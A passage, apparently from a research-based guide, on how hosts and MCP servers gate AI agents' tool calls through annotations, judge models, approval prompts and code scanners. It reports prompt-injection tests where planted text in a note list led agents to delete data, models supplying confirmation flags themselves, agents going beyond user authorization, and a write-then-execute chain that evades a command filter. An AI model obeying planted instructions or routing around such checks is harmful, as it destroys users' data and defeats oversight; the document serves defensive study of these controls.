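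A separate model can instead check each tool call against what the user said. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that does this for actions that would otherwise need approval. This model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so planted text is less likely to influence its decisions. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user authorized. That sample is small, and newer models may do better.

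| | Rules over labels | A model that judges each call |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only effects that have a label | Any effect the model recognises |
| Predictability | The same call with the same labels and context gets the same verdict | The verdict can change with the wording or from one run to the next |
| Cost | Labelling and writing rules, then almost nothing per call | Little preparation, then time and money for every judgement |

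A miss rate of 17 percent is too high for a limit that begins with "never". If that rate held for permanent deletions, about one in six would get through. Labels assigned by a model aren't obviously better, since in Yan's test they let through 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. But a person can check labels and correct the wrong ones in advance, which isn't possible with a judge's future decisions.

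The judge model does better than rules over labels when no label could determine whether an action is allowed. If the assistant writes "we accept your offer of 4,000 dollars" to a supplier, a rule over labels treats the message like any other email to that address, while the judge model can read it and recognise a purchase.

Some systems use both. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a plan before the agent reads any outside content, with a list of expected tools and a checklist for their arguments. Calls that follow the plan go ahead. When a call departs from the plan, DRIFT checks whether the tool is labelled Read, Write or Execute. It allows Read calls automatically, while a second model judges whether Write and Execute calls fit the user's request. If a call doesn't fit, DRIFT asks the user. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT reduced successful attacks from 30.7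 to 1.4 percent, but it also removes suspicious instructions from the agent's memory, so the second model doesn't account for the whole reduction.

DRIFT calls its judge only for risky departures from the plan. This saves time and money but makes the labels matter more. If search_web is labelled Read, a search that reveals confidential plans goes ahead without the judge checking it.

Dogwood puts the judgement inside a rule. One of AWS's examples forbids the agent from filing a dispute if a separate check finds a US Social Security number in the description with a confidence of at least 0.2. The office could combine rules and judgement in a similar way for outgoing mail. A label would identify the tools that send data out, the recipient's address would settle most cases, and a model would read only the messages addressed to outsiders. Once the tools are split and labelled, the engine can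 refuse permanent deletion without any such judgement.

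## When labels are missing

The safe version of the Cedar rule against permanent loss refuses every tool that lacks a label. How much this restricts an agent depends on how many tools lack labels, and three studies from 2026 give very different figures.

Trofimov and Novikov queried every remote server (one that runs on the provider's computers) in the official MCP registry, a public directory, and recorded the annotations of 98,291 tools. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar randomly sampled 400 servers that users install on their own machines, all distributed through npm, a service for JavaScript programs. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected tools from 100 servers with many GitHub stars.

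| Source | Tools counted | Number | Without annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | Remote servers that responded | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| The same, without the largest publisher | – | 54,064 | 47.2% |
| Afsar | Random draw of npm servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 popular servers | 1,856 | 82.5% |

In the largest count, one publisher supplies 45 percent of the tools, spread over 1,274 servers, and sets all four annotations on every tool. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share rises from about a quarter to almost half. No study weights tools by how often people use them, so none of the figures measures how likely a given call is to go to an unlabelled tool.

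The studies also reached different parts of the ecosystem. Almost half of the 9,234 remote servers failed to connect. Only 195 of Afsar's 400 servers started, because Afsar tried each one once, without passwords or repairs. By the same method, only 41.5 percent of tools on a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers were unlabelled, so Afsar concludes that curated samples look better than the ecosystem as a whole. The popular servers in the third study suggest the opposite. Shi and colleagues searched for vulnerabilities in February 2026, and if they collected the tools at about the same time, some providers may have added labels since.

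Providers seem to label all of a server's tools or none of them. Of the 194 servers in Afsar's sample that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on all of them and 122 had none. An office could therefore have complete labels for its mail server and none for its file server. Checking one tool per server will usually be enough to find the gaps.

### Labels that carry no information

Even when a label is present, it may not help the host decide anything. In Trofimov and Novikov's count, 65.8 percent of tools set destructiveHint, but most of these are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9 percent of all tools have a destructiveHint that applies, and 3.1 percent are marked destructive. Leaving out the largest publisher barely changes the last two figures.

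That publisher's tools also share a template. One combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9 percent of all tools, but only 7.3 percent when that publisher's tools are excluded. The template may be accurate if the tools all look things up. But the labels don't show whether anyone considered each tool separately, and Trofimov and Novikov draw no conclusions about what the providers intended.

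A label's effect also depends on the host's defaults. A host that follows MCP's cautious defaults already treats an unlabelled delete_file as destructive, so adding `destructiveHint: true` changes nothing, and only labels that mark a tool as safe make a difference. If a host instead runs any tool that lacks a warning, only the warnings matter, and few tools have them. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

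### Two places to ask the user

A person can stop a call when the host shows an approval prompt before forwarding it, or when the server sends the user a question through elicitation before acting on it. Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and the host declares that support with each request.

If the host can't show the question, the server must either proceed without an answer (failing open) or refuse (failing closed). Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires servers to handle this case but doesn't specify which to do. AWS advises servers behind its gateway to use default values or skip the operation. For delete_file, skipping fails closed, but a default answer of "yes" fails open. In Model Context Protocol's Python development kit, a host without code for showing questions returns an error, and the call fails.

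In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied confirmation in both servers and hosts. They found that a server for managing Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines, proceeds by default when it cannot ask the user for confirmation through elicitation. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but many hosts do not gate them.

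### How servers confirm destructive calls

Yao and colleagues call a tool destructive if at least one call to it could permanently erase or overwrite data, send a message, transfer money or run any command the caller chooses. This definition is broader than MCP's and covers delete_file, run_query, send_mail and place_order, but not move_to_trash, which the user can reverse. They sort destructive tools into five tiers according to what happens by default.

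| Tier | What a call to delete_file would do | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Delete the file, with no warning label and no question | 70% |
| T1 | Delete the file, although the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | Delete the file once the call includes a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Ask the user if the host can show the question, and otherwise delete the file | 0.2% |
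| T4 | Refuse unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

So about 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation on the server at all. The estimate comes from the servers' source code:

1. Yao and colleagues took the 200 most-starred eligible code repositories in the registry and 800 others at random.
2. A program found 16,711 tools in them and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, for instance because of a verb such as "delete" in the name.
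3. Two language models from different companies read the code behind 366 of the flagged tools and coded each one. A third model settled disagreements. The result was 269 destructive tools.

The two models agreed on the tier for 95 percent of tools and on whether a tool was destructive for 89 percent. After correcting for chance agreement, these scores are 0.93 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same tier as the models for 58, and gave the same answer on destructiveness for 51 of the 56 they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models had labelled an action as destructive but the people judged it reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Both models also chose the correct tier in all 54 test cases with known answers.

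The weak part is the flagging program, which left 83 percent of the destructive tools unflagged in 40 repositories that the models listed in full. Yao and colleagues added these tools back into the estimate, which makes the split between the lowest two tiers very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for T0 runs from 43 to 88 percent. The combined share for T0 and T1 is more certain, between 82 and 95 percent.

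Few servers use elicitation, and most of those that do can still act without the user's answer. The 1,000 repositories contain 168 tools that ask the user by default before a destructive action. If the host can't show the question, 38 refuse, 30 proceed, and 100 accept a confirmation that the model can set. Requiring `confirm: true` may make a careful model reconsider, but it doesn't involve the user.

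### What hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source hosts, of which 25 are applications and 16 are development kits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host does with an ordinary MCP call in a fresh setup. A second agent, from another company, independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for all of them.

| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | Development kits |
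|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 7 | 0 |
| Decide from the annotations | 1 | 0 |
| Let a model decide | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

OpenAI's Codex CLI is the only host that decides from annotations. It asks for approval unless a tool is read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed. In 39 of the other 40 hosts, a destructive label had no effect on the call, because they ask or don't ask regardless of the label. The exception is Qwen Code, where a model makes the decision. Labels that mark a tool as safe have slightly more influence, since VS Code skips its prompt for read-only tools.

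The development kits leave approval to whoever builds the application because some agents run overnight with nobody to ask. Seven of the kits include an approval option that is off by default, and another five let programmers insert their own check before a call. But a programmer who doesn't know about these options will release an agent with no approval step.

In a larger study, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used a language model to classify 1,723 little-known applications on GitHub. They found a blocking approval step in 37.2 percent, close to the 8 of 25 applications (32 percent) in the smaller study that ask or follow annotations by default. The figures aren't quite comparable, because an approval step can exist in the code without being on. In 77.2 percent, users could switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and 20.0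 percent had neither control. Switching on a whole server is a weak control for unlabelled tools, because it also allows any tool that the server adds later.

### Live tests with planted instructions

Yao and colleagues also ran seven of the hosts against a small test server with a tool for deleting notes. The user asked for one note to be deleted. When the tool had only a destructive label, five hosts deleted the note without asking. When the server required a confirmation flag, the model supplied it. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, included the flag in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it. None of the five hosts deleted the note when the server required an answer from the user.

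In a second test, the server's list of notes contained a planted request to delete another note. Five low-cost models each ran 240 times across four development kits.

| Protection on the server | Attempts to delete the second note | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive label only | 180 | 180 |
| Confirmation flag, not mentioned in the planted text | 169 | 127 |
| Confirmation flag, mentioned in the planted text | 175 | 172 |

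When a label was the only safeguard, every attempt to delete the second note succeeded. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never tried, while GPT-4o-mini deleted the note in 215 of its 240 runs. The choice of development kit made little difference.

Stronger models resist planted text much better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by Trajectory Labs in which attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average, even with permission checks off. These results are less reassuring about mistakes, since Lemkin, Yue and Crane all lost data with no attacker involved.

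### Combining both sides

Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host to measure how often a tool runs without a person's approval. Neither the host nor the server requires approval in 60.7 percent of pairs with the 25 applications, and in 74.9 percent of pairs with all 41 hosts. In the pairs with applications, the host requires approval in 31.9 percent and the server in only 2.9 percent.

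They then calculated what would happen if one side changed its behaviour. The table gives shares of pairs with the 25 applications.

| Change | Destructive tool runs unapproved | Server refuses because it can't ask | Harmless tool triggers a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host supports elicitation | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless the tool is labelled safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
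| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would achieve little, since so few servers use it. If servers always failed closed, they would prevent the damage but also block most of the work. Some would refuse calls that the user had already approved in the host, because a server can't detect that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain approval, so that a server needs to refuse only when nobody has been asked.

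The third change, in which hosts ask about any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, has by far the largest effect. The remaining 5.4 percent are destructive tools whose labels exempt them. Some of those labels are presumably wrong, but others may be correct because, under MCP's own definition, an action that only adds something, such as sending an email, is not destructive. Including the tools that the program failed to flag raises the remainder to at least 10.6 percent across all hosts.

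These percentages are shares of software combinations, not of users or calls. The 60.7 percent is close to the share of applications without an approval step (16 of 25), so it depends heavily on which applications are listed. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5 percent, though Yao and colleagues assessed these only from documentation. The average office probably does better than 60.7 percent, but an office whose host has no approval step does much worse.

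### One day with the office assistant

The last column of that table covers only harmless tools that look risky to the program, not every search or file listing. Suppose an office's agent makes 100 calls a day to risky-looking tools, 20 to destructive tools and 80 to harmless ones. This example assumes both numbers and an even spread of calls over the pairs in the study. With today's defaults, about 12 of the 20 destructive calls would run unapproved, and the user would answer 26 questions about harmless ones. If hosts asked unless a tool was labelled safe, one destructive call would run unapproved, and the user would answer 66 questions about harmless ones. The user would have 11 more chances to stop a destructive call, but 40 more interruptions.

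The number of approval prompts for the office assistant depends on how its tools are labelled. The next table shows the prompts from a host that asks for approval unless a tool is labelled safe, based on assumed numbers of calls per day. In the "read-only exempt" column, the host skips the prompt only for read-only tools. The last column uses the company's own labels and the user's limits, with run_query split into a reading tool and a changing tool. It assumes that the user has agreed to web searches, that five emails go to outsiders and that one order costs more than 50 dollars.

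| Tool | Calls (assumed) | No labels | MCP labels | MCP labels, only read-only exempt | Company's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_web | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| read_mail | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| list_files | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| send_mail | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| move_to_trash | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| delete_file | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0, both refused |
| run_query | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0, one refused |
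| place_order | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total prompts** | **200** | **200** | **52** | **70** | **6** |

In Yan's user study, people who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each. At that speed, the office's user would spend 27 minutes a day on prompts if no tool had labels, about 7 minutes with MCP's labels, and less than a minute with the company's labels.

MCP's labels cut the prompts by three quarters, but they keep some of the wrong ones. The host asks about every file that goes to the trash but not about the order for the 900-dollar chair, because placing an order is not destructive in MCP's sense. Exempting only read-only tools makes the host ask about the order too, but adds 18 prompts. Codex CLI's rule gives the same result here, since send_mail and place_order are both labelled open-world.

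### What happens when people see too many prompts

Yao and colleagues measure whether a person has to answer a prompt, but they don't check whether the person reads it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But when Anthropic ran a test with one dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, the share of testers who stopped it fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. With no labels, the office's user would reach the fiftieth prompt after a quarter of the day's work. If the same rate held, the user would approve 19 out of 20 unwanted deletions after that.

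Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with a model that judges each call. That model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where mistakes would have had no consequences for them. Still, real code reviews show a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments. In the same projects, approval rates for code written by people fell.

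Some users turn permission prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions run without approval. In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

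Reducing the number of prompts doesn't guarantee better answers, though. Yan had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on each action separately. The other first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, and then saw 10.9 prompts on average. The group with rules approved 66.8 percent of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3 percent in the group without. When the agent wanted to permanently delete an old timesheet, 17 of 29 people with rules agreed, compared with 12 of 34 without. The comparison is imperfect, because people with rules saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". But they chose it for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had mostly postponed the decision.

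The content of permission prompts may matter as much as their number. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of single permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action, which requires a label for recoverability. For an unlabelled tool, the host can show little more than a name, a description and some arguments, so the user has to guess in the cases where a good prompt would help most.

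### Allow, ask, refuse or label

Suppose the office's file provider adds a tool named tidy_folder without labels. The company can let the agent use it, ask the user for approval each time, block it, or have someone label it.

Letting an unlabeled action run makes sense if the agent can't do lasting harm, for example in a sandbox, an isolated environment with copies of the files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that approving sandboxed actions automatically cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 percent. This reduction depends on somebody configuring the sandbox correctly. A sandbox also doesn't help with a live mailbox, because emails sent to customers leave the sandbox.

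Asking the user for approval keeps an unlabeled tool available, and works well if the agent uses it only about twice a week. It fails when no user is present. Codex CLI handles this case sensibly. When Yao and colleagues ran it without a user, it refused the calls because no one could approve them.

Refusing unlabeled tools is the only choice that enforces the rule "never delete anything for good" without relying on someone to pay attention. GitHub's MCP server offers a broad version of this, a read-only mode that about 17 percent of its users enable. Morrow (2026) explains in *Scaling GitHub for your Agents* that the mode corresponds directly to readOnlyHint. GitHub recommends it for "safe exploration". OKD, an open-source platform for running applications, documents a similar switch for an MCP server, along with a list for turning off individual tools such as pods_delete. These settings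 are on the server, so they work even if the host ignores labels.

The 17 percent doesn't show how many people wanted such a limit. Morrow says most users kept the default settings, even though changing them took only a few lines of configuration. A safer default would therefore reach many more people than adding another option would. GitHub's server already does something similar by hiding tools that a user's personal access token doesn't have permission to use.

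A general read-only filter would work badly elsewhere, because it relies on providers to label their tools. If a host applied one to the 194 servers in Afsar's sample, 122 would lose every tool, including those that only read. Even with perfect labels, the office assistant could no longer send mail, place orders or move anything to the trash.

Labelling tidy_folder takes more effort at first but soon saves time. At eight tools an hour, labelling one takes seven and a half minutes. Answering forty prompts a day at 8 seconds each takes more than five minutes, so for a tool that the agent uses as often as run_query, the label has saved more time than it took by the end of the second day.

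A language model can draft the labels, but someone at the company has to check them before the rules depend on them. Checking only the labels the model doubts isn't enough, because Yan's model was seldom unsure where it was wrong. It had low confidence in its labels for only 3 of 120 tools, and asking the user about such cases raised needless interventions from 4 to 7 percent.

The best default for the office assistant is to refuse calls to a new tool until someone has labelled it. The company has to set this up in its host or gateway, because most hosts will otherwise run tidy_folder the first time the model calls it.

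## When labels are wrong

Once the company has labelled tidy_folder, the policy engine acts on that label until somebody changes it. Suppose the tool moved old drafts into a subfolder when the company checked it, but a later version deletes them. The new code may be a few lines in a helper function, far from the annotations, and MCP doesn't check the code against them. A label can also become wrong without any change to the code. If an administrator shortens the trash period from 30 days to one, move_to_trash now counts as causing permanent loss under the company's definition. Other labels are wrong from the start because the provider went by a tool's name or copied the values from the tool above it.

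### What each kind of error costs

If a harmful call is labeled safe, the host lets it run. Labeling a harmless call as dangerous makes the host ask a needless question or refuse the call.

| Label | Wrongly safe value | Possible result | Wrongly alarming value | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | true for a tool that changes records | The host skips the prompt | false for a lookup | A prompt for every lookup |
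| destructiveHint | false for the new tidy_folder | The drafts disappear | true for a tool that only adds a row | A warning before each new row |
| idempotentHint | true for place_order | The host retries after a timeout, and two chairs arrive | false for delete_file | The host doesn't retry, and someone has to check whether the file is gone |
| openWorldHint | false for a web search | The host trusts a stranger's text | true for list_files | The host distrusts ordinary file names |
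| Permanent loss | false for delete_file | The engine allows the deletion | true for move_to_trash | The assistant can't tidy up |

Users complain when a wrong label causes needless prompts or refusals, but not when it lets a risky call run smoothly. If a company fixes labels only after complaints, nearly every correction will change a label from risky to safe, and some of those corrections will be mistakes. Someone therefore also has to look for risky calls that are labeled safe.

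Models that assign labels can be too strict or too lenient. The models that Yao and colleagues used labeled too many tools destructive, and correcting for this would remove about 12 percent of the tools counted as destructive. Yan's mapper was more lenient, letting through forbidden tools more often than it blocked permitted ones. A company that uses a model to label tools should find out which kind of error it makes more often before relying on it.

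### Descriptions that don't match the code

The largest body of evidence on honest error concerns tool descriptions rather than annotations. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers with what the tools' code does. They count a tool's name and argument schema as part of its description, because the model uses all three to choose tools.

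They define inconsistency in terms of functions (what the tool is for) and effects (what a call does to its surroundings). With F for functions and E for effects, a tool is inconsistent if:

```
F_claimed ≠ F_actual    or    E_actual ⊈ E_claimed
```

The definition requires a tool's claimed and actual functions to match exactly, but the actual effects only have to be among the claimed ones. It therefore catches only the dangerous kind of error about effects, where a tool has an effect it didn't declare. A tool that deletes without warning fails the test on effects, but one that warns of a deletion it never performs passes.

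The study divides inconsistencies into seven subtypes, four for functions and three for effects. The examples below are from the study. The last column adds what would happen if someone labelled each tool from its description.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does | Error in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches cloud storage as well | Wrongly safe: lacks "sends data out" |
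| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only | Wrongly alarming: has "sends data out" |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file | Wrongly safe: has readOnlyHint |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name | Wrongly alarming, if the labeller is cautious |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk first | Perhaps none |
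| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Opens the folder to every user of the computer, then searches | Wrongly safe: has readOnlyHint |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Uploads the search text to a remote server | Wrongly safe: lacks "sends data out" |

Some of the real cases would break the office user's limits. One tool submits orders to a trading exchange. According to its description, nothing happens without "explicit user approval", but the code submits the order at once. Another tool is described as running SQL "safely" on a salaries database, but it runs any statement and commits the changes. A third is described as converting PDFs locally, but it uploads the file to an outside service. Any of these descriptions could be left over from an earlier version or reflect a plan that the developer never finished, but a dishonest provider could write the same description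 on purpose.

### Asking the question both ways

Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, to find such cases. It works in four steps and never runs the tool.

1. It finds the tool's description and collects the relevant code: the function that handles the call, the project's own functions that it calls, up to three levels deep, and any sensitive operations, such as deleting a file or opening a network connection.
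2. It asks a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the description and the code are consistent.
3. It separately asks the same model whether they are inconsistent. Each answer includes a verdict, a subtype if there is one, and reasons.
4. If the two answers agree, including on the subtype, it accepts them. Otherwise it shows the model both sets of reasons and asks for a final decision.

Two questions are needed because the wording affects the model. Shi and colleagues checked 400 tools by hand and compared the methods. Precision is the share of flagged tools that are inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the method flags.

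| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only whether they are consistent | 95.88% | 47.21% |
| Asking only whether they are inconsistent | 78.80% | 100% |
| Both questions, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% |

The model missed more than half of the inconsistencies when it looked for agreement. When it looked for problems instead, it found them all but also flagged many sound tools. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so many of the final answers depended on arbitration. Having a model review labels with a single question, such as "Is this label correct?", will probably produce the same bias.

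The recall figure overstates how well DCIChecker would do in ordinary use. The 400 tools were split evenly between ones it had flagged and ones it had cleared, but in the full collection it cleared about eight times as many as it flagged. The reviewers found 8 wrong verdicts among the flagged tools and 5 (2.5 percent) among the cleared ones. If the same share of all 15,123 cleared tools is inconsistent, DCIChecker missed about 380, and its recall is roughly 83 percent. This estimate rests on only five misses, and sampling error alone would allow anything from just under 70 to about 94 percent.

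DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools, or 9.93 percent. Excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description to compare, the share was 11.2 percent. Adding the estimated misses and removing the false alarms gives about 13 percent.

About 35 percent of servers had at least one inconsistent tool, but 8 percent of servers accounted for 60 percent of the cases. On servers with several inconsistent tools, two thirds of those tools had the server's most common subtype of inconsistency. A company that finds one false description should therefore check the other tools on that server next, looking first for the same kind of mistake.

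### How far this applies to annotations

The study did not look at annotations, and about three quarters of its cases concerned functions, so it does not show that a tenth of annotations are false. The most common subtype, at 35.4 percent, was overclaiming, which usually means that a tool does less than it promises. Overclaiming can spoil a task, but it seldom makes a safe label false unless the missing feature is a safeguard, as with the promised approval for trading orders.

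The closest match to a wrong annotation is an undeclared side effect. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8 percent of the cases, or about 470 tools, which is just under 3 percent of the tools with a description. But a tool can have one problem without the other. A provider may leave a side effect out of the description and still correctly set readOnlyHint to false, or may describe a deletion accurately but copy the wrong annotation from another tool.

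The finding also applies when someone writes labels from descriptions, as Yan's mapper did. A model that reads "Search local files by name" will mark the tool read-only, however well it reasons, and so will a person with the same information. DCIChecker could be adapted to compare annotations with code, which might be easier than comparing free text because an annotation has only two values. In a test with artificial errors, DCIChecker detected 119 of 120 undeclared side effects but only 26 of 40 ambiguous descriptions, and annotations don't have the problem of ambiguous wording.

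No one yet knows how many annotations are wrong. Trofimov and Novikov did not call any of the tools they counted, and they note that measuring how far the annotations differ from the tools' behaviour would require analysing the implementations.

### Searching the code

The easiest way to check a label against the code is to search the code for suspicious operations. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for patterns such as commands that run another program or open a file for writing. A match in a tool labelled read-only would be a good reason to inspect that tool more closely.

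In a test on nine servers that had been made vulnerable for training, it flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, because its code search doesn't yet support JavaScript. Pattern matching also misses operations that the code performs indirectly, and it flags harmless code that contains a risky word. For instance, a file reader that writes a temporary copy would match the pattern for writing, and someone would have to decide whether the copy matters.

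A model that reads the code, as in DCIChecker, handles context better but needs the relevant code. DCIChecker doesn't follow calls into outside libraries, and 43 percent of the calls at its depth limit lead there. Results also depend heavily on what counts as a mismatch. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a Cisco scanner that compares implementations with descriptions made only two reports on a sample of 100 servers, both false alarms. The paper counted exploitable flaws, a much narrower category than inconsistencies of any kind.

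### Running the tool in a sandbox

Huang and colleagues' scanner can also run a server in an isolated container, send it hostile inputs and record which files it opens, which connections it makes and which programs it starts. This monitoring flagged all nine servers, whatever their language. But all nine were vulnerable by design, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate. Five of them, with flaws as different as a misleading name and outdated packages, received the same risk score of 60.7 out of 100. The monitor was probably reacting to something these servers have in common, such as how they start up, rather than to their particular flaws.

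For checking labels, the company can design more specific tests and run them on an account filled with test data.

| Label to check | Test | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint: true | Compare the account before and after a call | Changes that only certain arguments trigger |
| destructiveHint: false | Check that all the earlier data is still there | Deletion after a delay |
| idempotentHint: true | Make the same call twice and compare the results of each on the account | A repeat that arrives while the original call is still running |
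| openWorldHint: false | Log every network connection | Contact that a remote service makes on the tool's behalf |

One harmful result is enough to show that a tool is wrongly labelled safe, but the label can still be wrong after a hundred tests without one. For example, the new tidy_folder might delete only drafts older than a year, which a test on an account created this morning would not reveal.

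Getting the software to run is often the hard part. *My Credentials, Please* tried to start 7,222 local servers. It succeeded with 86.3 percent of those in Python and 72.7 percent of those in Node (JavaScript), but only 34.2 percent of those in C#, 23.5 percent in Go and 11.9 percent in Rust. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) completed a run for just 35 of 100 repositories. Many tools need a password, a paid account or realistic data before they do anything.

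Tan and colleagues' program plants recognisable secrets in files and settings, then looks for them in a tool's output. For safety, its optional exploration mode skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest actions such as deleting, writing or running something. A tool wrongly labelled as safe probably sounds harmless, so this mode would probably still try it, but it would skip a tool named update_contact that wrongly claims to be non-destructive. Tan and colleagues treat their results as positive evidence only, so a run that finds no leak doesn't show that there is none.

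### Testing chains of tools

Even if every label is reasonable for its own tool, two tools together can do something that neither label suggests. Suppose the office's database has a save_query tool, which stores a piece of SQL under a name, and a run_report tool, which runs a stored query. The provider labels save_query non-destructive because it only adds something, and run_report read-only because people are expected to store lookups. An agent could then delete data by saving a DELETE statement and running it as a report, though neither tool is labeled destructive.

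Zha and colleagues found the same pattern in real servers. In their main example, execute_command blocks commands that contain dangerous words such as "rm", which deletes files on many systems. But the server also has write_file, so an agent can write a blocked command into a script and run the script with execute_command.

Ordinary code analysis can't find this chain because neither tool's code calls the other. Only the agent connects them. Zha and colleagues' program, SCAN-MCP, therefore works as follows:

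1. It locates the code behind each tool on a server.
2. A model lists where outside input enters the tool and which risky operations it can reach, such as writing a file or running a command.
3. For every ordered pair of tools, a model judges whether the first could supply something the second uses, or make the second possible.
4. A program keeps chains of up to four tools that start with untrusted input, end in a risky operation and pass data along at least once.
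5. A model writes a trial attack for each remaining chain and states what effect it should have. For a sample of servers, people then carry out the attacks in a sandbox.

SCAN-MCP was run on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, 8,422 of which involved chains of tools. These reports are unconfirmed, so they don't measure how common the flaws are. People checked 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved chains. They then ran the last tool of each confirmed chain by itself, and the effect did not appear in any of the 19 cases, so checking tools one at a time would not have revealed the harmful behaviour.

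The filters that give SCAN-MCP its high precision discard at least a quarter of the real findings along with most of the false ones. Without them, it made 519 reports on the same sample, and people confirmed 168. The program also found no usable code for about a tenth of the tools. It looks for chains only within one server, so it would miss one in which the office assistant might save a file with one provider's tool and run it with another's. People tested 20 of the chain reports, but none of those came from servers with 50 or more tools, which supplied almost a third of all chain reports.

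### Permissions generated from the code

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses code analysis to restrict what a server can do, which is stronger than labeling it. A model reads the server's code and documentation five times, each time drafting a manifest, which is a list of the permissions the server needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. A second model merges the five drafts. The system then runs the server in a container that blocks everything not on the list.

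Bühler and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.9 percent for these manifests. They sent 96 of them to the servers' developers and got no reply for about three quarters. Developers accepted 17 and rejected 4, which gives the 80.9 percent. The developers who answered may not be typical, and a quick reply of "All seems correct!" doesn't prove that anyone checked the manifest against the code.

Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched 787 of their 816 decisions, or 96.4 percent, but most of these decisions were easy, such as deciding that a server doesn't use Bluetooth. The generator left out 23 permissions that the researchers had included. In the full set of 296 servers, the four most common permissions alone average nearly three per server. If the 48 servers were similar, they needed perhaps 150 to 200 permissions in total, and the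 generator would have missed more than one in ten. The paper reports a recall of 0.96, which is hard to reconcile with that many omissions.

An omission does much less harm in a manifest that a container enforces than in a label. If the manifest omits that a server writes files, the container blocks the writes, the tool breaks and somebody notices. A permission that the server doesn't need goes unnoticed and leaves more room for harm.

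The container stopped attacks that tried to access files or addresses outside the server's permissions, including one that tried to steal a login key. It did not stop attacks that misused what the server was allowed to do, such as an SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts a command into a database query.

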